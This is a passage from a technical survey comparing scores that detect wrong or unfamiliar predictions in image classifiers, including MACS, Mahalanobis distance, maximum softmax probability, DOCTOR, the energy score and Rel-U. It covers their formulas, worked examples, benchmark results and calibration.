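Papernot and McDaniel also define "confidence" as 1 minus the second-largest p_j(x). It measures how clearly one class beats the others. If the other neighbours of the unfamiliar animal are split between dogs and trucks, neither class has much support and the confidence is 1. Confidence was high for most inputs in their experiments, so they relied on credibility.

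They tested the method on small networks for three tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs. They used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Replacing the network's predictions hardly changed the accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN. On unfamiliar inputs, the average credibility was far below the average softmax probability:

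| Network | Unfamiliar input | Average credibility | Average MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

These averages make the comparison look more one-sided than it is, because the two scores have different scales. Credibility is the share of calibration inputs that fit their class no better than the new input, so it should average only around 50% or somewhat more even on ordinary inputs. The softmax score was above 80% for nearly all ordinary test images. Both scores therefore fell sharply on unfamiliar inputs, and the averages do not show which would have the higher AUROC.

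Papernot and McDaniel also searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images whose prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. Many of these images were mislabeled, and others were ambiguous, such as crops showing two digits.

The method has two drawbacks. It counts the neighbours' labels but ignores how far away the neighbours are, so an input far from all the training data can have high credibility if its nearest neighbours happen to share a class. It also has to search the training set's activations at every layer, and even in these small networks the first layers produced tens of thousands of activations per image. Papernot and McDaniel sped up the search with hashing, which quickly picks out likely neighbours.

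### How MACS turns a layer into a class estimate

MACS replaces the stored training set with a compact summary of each layer. It first shortens the layer's activations. If x is the vector entering a layer, the layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W and adds a vector of constants b. Appending a 1 to x allows Capelli and colleagues to combine the weights and constants into one matrix A:

y = Wx + b = A[x; 1]

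Singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into three factors:

A = PΣQᵀ

The columns of Q are directions in the space of the layer's inputs, all at right angles to one another. The numbers in Σ give the factor by which the layer stretches each direction, from largest to smallest. MACS keeps the first κ columns of Q, written Q′, and computes the input's coordinates along them:

v = Q′ᵀ[x; 1]

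The result is a vector of only κ numbers, which Capelli and colleagues call a corevector. For example, if a layer without bias terms multiplies the first of its two inputs by 3 and the second by 0.1, MACS with κ = 1 keeps the first input and drops the second, which barely affects the layer's output.

No other set of κ directions preserves the layer's output better on average if the inputs are random with mean zero and equal variance. Real activations don't meet this condition. For instance, none are negative after a ReLU. The shortened vector is therefore a reasonable approximation, but not the best possible one. It also discards any sign that an input is unfamiliar in directions the layer hardly uses, whereas the Mahalanobis detector gives extra weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary.

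MACS then groups the shortened training vectors into C clusters without using class labels. It first rescales the vectors by their training mean and variance, then fits a Gaussian mixture, a combination of C bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, covariance and share of the data. A new input gets a membership vector m, whose C entries add up to 1 and give the probability that the input belongs to each cluster.

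MACS then uses the labels of the training inputs to interpret the clusters, a step it takes from Liu and Arık. A cluster need not correspond to a class. Horses might split into several clusters, for example one for whole animals and another for heads. For each cluster, MACS records the share of its training inputs that belong to each class. These shares form a table U with one row per class and one column per cluster. The layer's class estimate g is the average of the columns, weighted by the input's memberships:

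g = Um

Suppose one cluster holds 80% cats, 10% dogs and 10% trucks, and another holds 30% cats, 60% dogs and 10% trucks. If an input has a membership of 0.8 in the first cluster and 0.2 in the second, its estimate for cat is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Its estimates for dog and truck are 0.2 and 0.1.

Results from Liu and Arık suggest how much class information remains in such a summary. They used a different clustering method, with 15 clusters in each of four layers, and averaged the layers' estimates. Their CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy was 86.9%, and the averaged estimates were right 84.5% of the time. The drop was larger, from 59% to 51%, for a network that sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories.

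### From the class estimates to a score

MACS places the layers' estimates side by side in a matrix G, the classification-map, instead of averaging them. G has one row per class and one column per layer. For each class, MACS also adds up the maps of all training inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class with an MSP above a chosen threshold δ. It then rescales each column to add up to 1, which gives an average map P for that class.

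The score compares the new input's map with the average map of the predicted class. It is the cosine similarity of the two, with both treated as long lists of numbers:

score = (sum of P × G over all classes and layers) / (‖P‖ × ‖G‖)

Here ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in P. P has no negative entries, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Consider a network with two layers and three classes: cat, dog and truck. It predicts "cat" for two inputs.

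| | Layer 1 estimate | Layer 2 estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average map for cat | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | – |
| First input | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.99 |
| Second input | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.57 |

For the second input, the products of matching entries add up to 0.17 in layer 1 and 0.56 in layer 2, or 0.73 in total. The square root of the sum of squares is 1.214 for the average map and 1.058 for the input, so the score is 0.73 / (1.214 × 1.058) = 0.57. Layer 2 alone would give 0.91, because "cat" is the leading class there for both the input and the average map. The low score comes mostly from layer 1, where the estimate is highest for "dog".

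Cosine similarity also reduces the influence of layers that contain little information about the class. The squared entries of an estimate spread evenly over 100 classes add up to 0.01, compared with 1 for an estimate that puts everything on one class. An early layer that responds only to colours and edges therefore has little effect on the score, and MACS does not need trained weights to reduce its influence.

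Rearranging the columns of both maps in the same way leaves the score unchanged, so the order of the layers has no effect. The "path" of an input is therefore a set of class estimates that MACS compares layer by layer.

MACS can also miss an input that lies far from all the training data. The memberships add up to 1, like softmax probabilities, no matter how far the input is from every cluster. Such an input may belong almost entirely to one cluster in each layer, and then it gets a low score only if those clusters are unusual for the predicted class.

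### What MACS needs and how it was tested

MACS needs class labels but no failure examples. Its two main settings are the length κ of the shortened vector and the number of clusters C. Capelli and colleagues chose both for each layer by checking how often the true class was among the three largest entries of the layer's estimate. The user also has to set δ and choose which layers to include.

The experiments tested MACS on two networks that had been trained on ImageNet and then retrained on CIFAR-100. VGG16, an older convolutional network, classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, and MACS used 13 of its 16 layers. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, classified 86.6% correctly, and MACS used 25 of its layers, two from each of the 12 blocks plus the output layer. Because MACS includes the output layer, its score is not independent of the network's own confidence.

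They used SVHN and Places365 as unfamiliar images, CIFAR-100 images with 13 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and four attacks. Besides MSP, the rivals were:

- DOCTOR, which measures how concentrated the softmax probabilities are on a few classes.
- Rel-U, which also uses the softmax probabilities but learns from correct and incorrect predictions which combinations of classes signal a mistake.
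- Feature squeezing, which filters the image in several ways and checks how much the output changes.
- The Mahalanobis detector, in a version for the last features and one for many layers. The second version uses failure examples to weight the layers.

On unfamiliar images, MACS was clearly better than MSP in only one of four comparisons. With ViT-B/16 and Places365, MACS had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for MSP. In the other three comparisons, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.01. MACS had a lower AUROC than MSP on ordinary mistakes, but a much higher AUROC on attacks that cause confident errors.

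Capelli and colleagues also measured the extra time per image on one graphics processor. The table lists it as a multiple of the network's own running time, so a value of 1 means the total time doubles.

| Method | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DOCTOR | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Rel-U | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| MACS | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 25 | 47 |
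| Feature squeezing | 290 | 180 |

MACS takes much less computation than the many-layer Mahalanobis detector, which runs a backward pass through the network for every image. Feature squeezing was slow mainly because of one of its filters. But MACS roughly doubles the running time of ViT-B/16 and almost quadruples that of VGG16, while the scores that use only the output add almost no time. Shortening the activations accounts for about 90% of the extra time on VGG16 and 60% on ViT-B/16.

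### Do more layers improve a distance score?

*A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023), a close forerunner of MACS, also compares an input's path with a typical one. It reduces each layer to one number, which measures how far the activations extend in the direction of the class means, with each class weighted by its softmax probability. These numbers form a curve, and the score is the inner product of this curve with the average curve of the training data. The method uses one average curve for all classes, while MACS has one map per class.

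On a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.95, compared with 0.83 for MSP. On ViT-B/16 it was 0.87, above MSP (0.83) but slightly below the Mahalanobis distance in a single layer (0.88).

The method of combining layers can matter more than the number of layers. On another convolutional network, Dadalto and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.91 from only the layer before the output and 0.92 from the whole curve. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to compare the same curves, the AUROC fell to 0.80.

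The broadest test so far, *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the path adds anything to a strong distance score.

One method averages each class's activations at every layer, then subtracts the predicted class's averages from a new input's activations. A small network, trained only on ordinary data, predicts the remainder at each layer from the remainder at the previous layer. Larger prediction errors indicate a more unusual path through the layers.

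They combined Mahalanobis++ with the part of this measure that Mahalanobis++ did not predict, giving that part a fixed weight. Across 38 networks and four benchmarks, the combination lowered the FPR at 95% in 131 of 152 cases. The average fell from 24.8% to 19.2% on far-OOD images, but only from 42.9% to 40.8% on near-OOD images. The extra calculation took about a third of a millisecond per image.

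De la Jara and colleagues suggest that the gains are smaller on near-OOD images because the network often assigns these images confidently to a plausible class, and the images then follow that class's usual path. If this is right, MACS should have the same weakness, since it gives a high score to any input that follows the usual path of its predicted class. Capelli and colleagues did not test this. Their OOD datasets, SVHN and Places365, are both far from CIFAR-100.

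Adding layers can also make detection worse. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) applied the network's output stage to intermediate layers and averaged the resulting confidence scores. They tried every combination of layers that included the last one. Single early layers were weak detectors. Averaging made little difference for vision transformers trained on class labels. It helped most with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, but in some larger models the error rate rose as they added more layers.

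The method for CLIP chooses the combination whose scores on ordinary images are most concentrated, so it needs no examples of failures. With one version of CLIP and ImageNet as the familiar set, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42% to 31%, but on SUN, a set of scenes, the share rose from 37% to 46%.

### Activation coverage

Activation coverage measures how common each neuron's state was in the training data. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) define this state as the neuron's activation multiplied by a gradient, with the product squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the activation would move the class probabilities away from being all equal, so the state reflects both how active the neuron is and how much it influences the output.

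A histogram of the training data gives the density of each state, and a setting r determines how high the density must be for full coverage:

coverage = min(density, r) / r

With r = 1.5, a state with density 2 has a coverage of 1, and a state with density 0.3 has a coverage of 0.2. The score averages the coverage over the neurons in each layer and adds up these averages. Unlike MACS, it doesn't compare the input with a particular class.

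On a network trained on CIFAR-10, coverage had an average AUROC of 0.95 over four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.93 for the nearest-neighbour distance. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.87 and 0.82. Coverage's average on CIFAR-100 includes a poor result on Places365, where its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.83 for the relative Mahalanobis score.

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to networks that predict a number instead of a class. They trained small networks on ten data sets and created unfamiliar inputs by adding large amounts of noise to ordinary ones. They compared coverage with two methods that measure how much repeated predictions vary, one using ten separate networks and the other randomly switching off neurons in a single network.

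Coverage had the strongest correlation with unfamiliarity on six of the ten data sets, but the weakest correlation with the size of ordinary prediction errors on seven. Franke and colleagues see this as a sign that coverage responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. It also means coverage is a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, at least in these small networks. The test was not strictly training-free, because they chose the settings using unfamiliar inputs generated the same way as the test inputs.

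### Spectral analysis

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) treats each layer's activations as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures its frequencies. The hypothesis is that the frequencies change more abruptly between layers when the network makes a mistake. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this change was on average 1.9% larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the variation between images. If both groups follow bell curves, it corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54.

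The full detector performs better, but it requires training. It combines the frequencies with other activation statistics and trains a second network on known mistakes, shifted images and attacks. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, its AUROC on ordinary mistakes was 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96. Removing the frequency measurements from the first run raised its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.96, so the detector's performance may not depend on them.

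The comparison with MSP is also doubtful. Arunan J reports an AUROC of 0.51 for MSP, hardly better than guessing, while Hendrycks and Gimpel found 0.93 for the same task on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The mistakes used for training and testing both came from the CIFAR-10 validation set. If they overlapped, the detector may partly have recognised images it had already seen.

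## The case for using only the model's outputs

MACS and the distance scores compare hidden activations with a record of the training data. A rival view holds that this comparison is unnecessary, at least for ordinary mistakes. Training already fits the softmax probabilities to the correct labels, so the probability of the predicted class should be a good estimate of the chance that the prediction is right. It also takes almost no computation. Capelli and colleagues, who built MACS, concede much of this when they write that "the model itself is its best estimator".

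### Why softmax probabilities should predict mistakes

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss of −log p, where p is the probability they give to the correct class. Suppose the training data contain many similar blurry photographs, of which 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. If the network gives all of them a cat probability of p and a dog probability of 1 − p, its average loss is:

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

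Suppose 70% of a group of similar photographs show cats, and a network gives each one a probability p of being a cat and 1 − p of not being one. Its average cross-entropy loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.76 for p = 0.9. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p = 0.7, which matches the true frequency. A network with p = 0.7 would label every photograph in the group "cat" with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.7, and it would be right 70% of the time.

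If the model's probabilities were exact for every input, no score could detect mistakes better than MSP. In *DOCTOR*, Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) showed that the ideal detector rejects an input when its true probability of error exceeds a threshold. With exact probabilities, the probability of error is 1 − MSP. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and uses the term "strong calibration" for probabilities that are exact for every input.

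Real networks don't meet this condition. Among inputs with an MSP of 0.8, the network might have a 95% chance of being right on some and only 65% on others. Any score that could distinguish these two groups would add information to MSP, and the hidden layers are one possible source of such a score. The argument also assumes that inputs come from the same source as the training data and that no attacker is causing confident errors. MSP is therefore the natural default in theory, but only experiments can show whether another score beats it.

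### DOCTOR and the energy score

MSP ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, which *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) lists as a limitation. DOCTOR, the score that Granese and colleagues proposed, uses all the probabilities by adding up their squares:

g = sum over all classes k of p(class k)²

DOCTOR computes g, the chance that two labels drawn at random from the network's probabilities would be the same. It is 1 if one class has all the probability, and 1/3 if three classes share it equally. DOCTOR rejects an input when (1 − g)/g exceeds a threshold, so it rejects inputs with a low g. If the softmax probabilities are exact, the true probability of error lies between 1 − √g and 1 − g. This range widens as the probabilities become less accurate.

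The energy score works with the logits instead. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it for recognising unfamiliar inputs. With the sign chosen so that higher means more trustworthy, it is:

energy score = log(sum over all classes k of e^(logit k))

The sum is the one that softmax divides by, which links the two scores:

log MSP = largest logit − energy score

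Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes some of the information that separates them from unfamiliar ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph and an SVHN house number almost the same MSP, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The table gives all three scores for the cat photograph from the first section, with logits of 3, 1 and 0, and for two variations.

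| Logits | MSP | DOCTOR (g) | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.727 | 3.17 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.844 | 0.727 | 5.17 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.498 | 0.497 | 5.70 |

In the first row, the exponentials add up to 23.80, whose logarithm is 3.17. The squared probabilities are 0.712, 0.013 and 0.002, which add up to 0.727. DOCTOR's range for the probability of error is then 0.147 to 0.273, and the network's estimate, 1 − 0.844 = 0.156, falls inside it.

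The second row adds 2 to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the energy score increases. In the third row, two classes are tied, and the prediction is no better than a coin toss. MSP and DOCTOR both drop to about 0.5, but the energy score is the highest of the three rows because both leading logits are large.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score reflects how common an input is in the training data. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The score still worked fairly well in their tests. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR at 95% over six unfamiliar datasets was 51% for MSP and 33% for the energy score. The average AUROC rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

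The energy score is much worse than MSP at finding ordinary mistakes, as the coin-toss example suggests. On CIFAR-100, Granese and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 for the energy score and 0.87 for MSP.

DOCTOR and MSP usually rank inputs similarly, but their rankings can differ. For example, MSP is slightly higher for an input with probabilities of 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22 than for one with 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01. DOCTOR is clearly higher for the second input (0.49 against 0.40), because two classes hold nearly all of its probability. If the probabilities are exact, MSP ranks the two inputs correctly.

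In the experiments of Granese and colleagues, DOCTOR and MSP performed almost equally well. Using only the outputs, DOCTOR had an AUROC of 0.940 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.938 and 0.869 for MSP. They also report a small lead for DOCTOR on IMDb film reviews, 0.844 against 0.837. But the reviews have only two classes, and in that case g rises whenever MSP does. Both scores then rank the reviews identically and should have the same AUROC, so the difference between their formulas can't explain the reported lead.

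A second version of DOCTOR first alters the input slightly, which raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 0.882. This version needs a backward pass through the network, and Granese and colleagues chose the size of the alteration based on how well it worked in the same experiments.

### Ordinary mistakes in the MACS tests

Capelli and colleagues compared MACS with these scores on the CIFAR-100 test photographs. They counted photographs the network classified correctly as good inputs and those it misclassified as bad ones.

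| Score | VGG16, AUROC | VGG16, FPR at 95% | ViT-B/16, AUROC | ViT-B/16, FPR at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.87 | 65% | 0.90 | 57% |
| DOCTOR | 0.87 | 64% | 0.90 | 58% |
| MACS | 0.83 | 63% | 0.87 | 55% |
| Feature squeezing | 0.85 | 76% | 0.86 | 75% |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.46 | 97% | 0.72 | 83% |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.61 | 92% | 0.56 | 90% |

The Mahalanobis detector did badly, even the many-layer version, which Capelli and colleagues trained on known mistakes. Rel-U, which also learns from mistakes, had a lower AUROC than MSP on both networks.

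MSP had a higher AUROC than MACS, but MACS accepted slightly fewer wrong answers at the 95% threshold. The two results are compatible because the FPR at 95% is measured at one threshold, while the AUROC is 1 minus the average FPR over all thresholds, from accepting none of the good inputs to accepting all of them.

Suppose two detectors each score 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones:

- Detector A scores 17 correct answers above all the wrong ones. Two more outscore only four wrong answers, and the last outscores none. This gives 170 + 8 = 178 correctly ordered pairs out of 200, an AUROC of 0.89. Accepting 19 of the 20 correct answers, or 95%, also lets in six wrong ones.
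- Detector B scores only 13 correct answers above all the wrong ones. Six more outscore five wrong answers, and the last outscores none. This gives 130 + 30 = 160 ordered pairs, an AUROC of 0.80, but accepting 19 correct answers lets in only five wrong ones.

MSP resembles detector A, and MACS resembles detector B. Capelli and colleagues found that MACS rarely gives a score close to 1. It lowers the scores of many wrong answers, but also those of some correct ones.

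They consider the lower FPR more useful in practice, since a system mainly needs low scores for doubtful answers. That is true for a system that must accept 95% of correct answers, but one that can reject more of them would do better with MSP at at least some of the stricter thresholds, because MSP has the higher AUROC. The advantage of MACS is also small. Two percentage points is about 46 of VGG16's 2,300 mistakes and 27 of ViT-B/16's 1,336, a difference that could be due to chance.

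A higher AUROC also need not mean higher accuracy among the accepted answers, as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) points out.

### Comparisons of many scores

The best-known evidence for using only the outputs is the 2022 study by Jaeger and colleagues. They compared scores from several research fields on six image datasets, including tissue samples and wildlife camera photographs, and on shifted versions of these datasets. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. Unlike the AUROC, this measure also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes.

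No published method beat the softmax baselines across this range. The baselines were maximum softmax probability (MSP) and a variant that averages the probabilities over 50 passes, each with some neurons randomly switched off. At least one of the two was best or close to best in every setting except unfamiliar classes. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the average error rate was 1.4% for MSP and 2.1% for the Mahalanobis distance. On the wildlife photographs, the rates were 8.6% and 18.8%, respectively.

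Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. When one logit exceeds all the others by about 17 or more, the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds that class's probability to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank these inputs against each other. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC of MSP for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.95. Comparisons that compute MSP in 32-bit arithmetic may therefore exaggerate the benefit of using hidden layers.

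The Mahalanobis distance was the only hidden-layer distance in that study. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested more of them in a comparison of 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers. It used 75 sets of corrupted photographs and two sets of naturally difficult images, such as drawings and sculptures of ImageNet classes. The good inputs were again the ones the network classified correctly. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks.

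| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| Energy score | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.456 | 0.802 | 0.786 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| MSP combined with a feature distance | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

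No distance score beat MSP on its own, and on ViT-B/16 the distance scores were no better than guessing. Scaling the features made little difference here, although it helped greatly with unfamiliar images. The combination in the last row improved on MSP by less than 0.01. Shin and Kim chose its weights using known mistakes on ordinary photographs, so the combination is not strictly training-free.

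Hidden-layer scores did perform better in some cases. On corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, a score based on the distance between an input's features and the nearest class boundary had an AUROC of 0.801 for one network, compared with 0.792 for MSP.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested another alternative on unaltered photographs. They changed each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by two degrees, and measured how much the prediction and its confidence changed. Across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, this consistency score averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for MSP and 0.78 for the energy score.

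They traced the poor result to overlap with the output. A small change to an image is likely to alter the prediction only if the two largest logits are already close, and the gap between them can be computed from the original output. Among inputs with similar gaps, how far the logits moved predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515. Even among confident predictions, with an MSP of at least 0.9, the gap had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the consistency score.

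One method did beat MSP by averaging the confidence over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. It still uses only outputs, but each copy needs another pass through the network. Gillis and Trappenberg regard deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, as the gold standard for estimating uncertainty. The compute an ensemble needs grows with the number of networks.

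The rejection mechanism that some networks learn in training may be unnecessary. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) reports that earlier work found MSP remains a strong score for these networks when it replaces that mechanism.

These results show that MSP is hard to beat, but it still misses many mistakes. Shin and Kim measured its AUROC at between 0.85 and 0.88 for nine networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

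### Ranking and calibration

The AUROC and the FPR at 95% TPR depend only on the order of the scores. A score is calibrated if its values also match how often the predictions are correct, so that 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct.

A score can rank inputs well without being calibrated, as the noise example in the first section showed. Conversely, a classifier with 77% accuracy could give every prediction a score of 0.77, which would be perfectly calibrated on average but useless for deciding which predictions to reject.

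*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) describes two common ways to check calibration. A reliability diagram groups predictions by their score and plots the accuracy of each group. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points above it mean the score is too low. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by group size. If 60 predictions have an average score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and 40 have an average score of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.65, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

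Both methods check averages over groups, so they can't confirm the stronger condition that makes MSP optimal, which must hold for every input. Grefsrud and colleagues also note that studies disagree about how well calibrated neural networks are.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant T. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of inputs by MSP only when there are two classes, although Kalita and Singh and *Knowing When to Answer* both state that it leaves the ranking unchanged. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) uses two inputs, with probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22), to show that MSP can favour the first while the gap between the top two classes favours the second. Setting T = 0.5 also reverses their order by MSP, because the MSPs become 0.70 and 0.75. The effect was tiny in Kalita and Singh's tests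 on convolutional networks, where temperature scaling changed the average AUROC by at most 0.001 on each of four datasets.

In the reliability diagrams of Capelli and colleagues, MACS was under-confident on both networks, meaning predictions were right more often than its scores indicated. Accuracy rose steadily with the MACS score, while the curves for DOCTOR, Rel-U and feature squeezing had sudden jumps, as did the curve for MSP on ViT-B/16.

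The steady rise is useful because a simple rescaling fitted on labelled data could turn MACS scores into reasonable probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the other scores are badly calibrated, because Capelli and colleagues attribute the jumps to the small number of low-scoring predictions, which makes the accuracy of those groups erratic. Jaeger and colleagues found that other scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, can be about as well calibrated as MSP after rescaling. They recommend treating calibration and ranking as separate tasks.

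Good calibration on familiar inputs is also weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on three synthetic two-class datasets with known true probabilities. All six were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test points, but none of the four methods based on neural networks consistently became less certain far from the training data.

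## The case for training a detector on examples of failure

The scores described so far use formulas chosen without examples of failure. MSP uses only the largest probability, DOCTOR treats every pair of classes alike, and the Mahalanobis detector gives the most weight to directions in which the training data vary least. Each formula is based on a guess about which signals accompany an unreliable answer. The argument for training a detector is that known failures can be used to check that guess.

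Ordinary training data often can't settle which inputs a detector should reject first. In the earlier two-point example, the answer depended on whether the failures were unfamiliar inputs or ordinary mistakes. The best layer to use can also depend on the kind of failure. Lee and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis score at several depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and earlier layers often did better than the last one at detecting shrunken ImageNet photographs, LSUN scenes, and one kind of attack. A formula that uses only the last layer misses the signals in earlier layers, while a plain average across layers gives useless layers as much weight as useful ones. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark on medical images in which no confidence score was best in every setting.

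### Learning which classes get confused

MSP and DOCTOR take no account of which classes share the probability. A photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog gets the same score as one with 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck, although the network may confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, proposed Rel-U, which learns such differences from hundreds or a few thousand predictions marked right or wrong. It gives each pair of classes a weight d_ij and computes:

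uncertainty = sum over all classes i and j of d_ij × p(class i) × p(class j)

The score is the uncertainty with a minus sign. If every d_ij is 1 for different classes and 0 for a class paired with itself, the uncertainty equals 1 − g, so DOCTOR is a special case. Rel-U instead chooses the weights that minimise:

(1 − λ) × (average uncertainty of right predictions) − λ × (average uncertainty of wrong predictions)

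The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the wrong predictions count. The weights must be symmetric and can't be negative, and a class paired with itself must have weight 0. There is also a cap on their overall size, because otherwise scaling them up could lower the objective forever. The solution needs no step-by-step optimisation. For two different classes, it is:

d_ij = max(0, λ × W_ij − (1 − λ) × R_ij) / Z

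Here W_ij is the average of p(class i) × p(class j) over the wrong predictions, R_ij is the same average over the right ones, and Z is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the network tends to split probability between them when it is wrong but not when it is right.

Suppose the average product for cat and dog is 0.20 among wrong predictions and 0.06 among right ones, and the averages for cat and truck are 0.04 and 0.02. With λ = 0.5 and Z = 1, the weights are 0.07 and 0.01. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so the photograph split between cat and dog has an uncertainty of 2 × 0.07 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.029, and the one split between cat and truck has an uncertainty of 0.004. On CIFAR-10, where most misclassified dogs were labelled cats and vice versa, Rel-U learned a high weight for that pair.

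The table shows the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of right ones. The last column gives the results for a small neural network that Dadalto and colleagues trained on hidden activations, using the same marked predictions.

| Classifier and data | MSP | DOCTOR | Rel-U | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 37.3% |
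| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 14.3% | 14.1% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% | 63.3% |

The small network did worse than MSP every time, so training on failure examples doesn't guarantee a better detector. The network can fit many more patterns than Rel-U, and the two CIFAR-10 classifiers made fewer than about 600 mistakes on the whole test set, which is probably too few to separate real patterns from accidental ones.

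Rel-U's lead over DOCTOR also depends on tuning and on how well the network is calibrated. Both methods had a temperature and a small input alteration, which Dadalto and colleagues tuned on the marked predictions. With these settings left at their defaults, DOCTOR accepted slightly fewer mistakes than Rel-U on all four classifiers. Rel-U was far better on one badly calibrated ImageNet network, accepting 52% of the mistakes compared with 76% for DOCTOR. After temperature scaling, the figures were 53% and 55%, so most of Rel-U's advantage came from correcting poor calibration, which a single constant could fix.

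In tests on CIFAR-100 by Capelli and colleagues, Rel-U accepted 80% of VGG16's mistakes and 78% of ViT-B/16's. MSP accepted 65% and 57%, respectively.

### Learning confidence from the classifier's own mistakes

Another design attaches a trained branch to the classifier's last hidden layer. The branch outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1 for each input. In the version of DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, the classifier and the branch learn together, and the network can buy hints. Training mixes the classifier's probabilities with the correct answer:

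p′(class k) = c × p(class k) + (1 − c) × y_k

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is:

loss = −log p′(correct class) − λ log c

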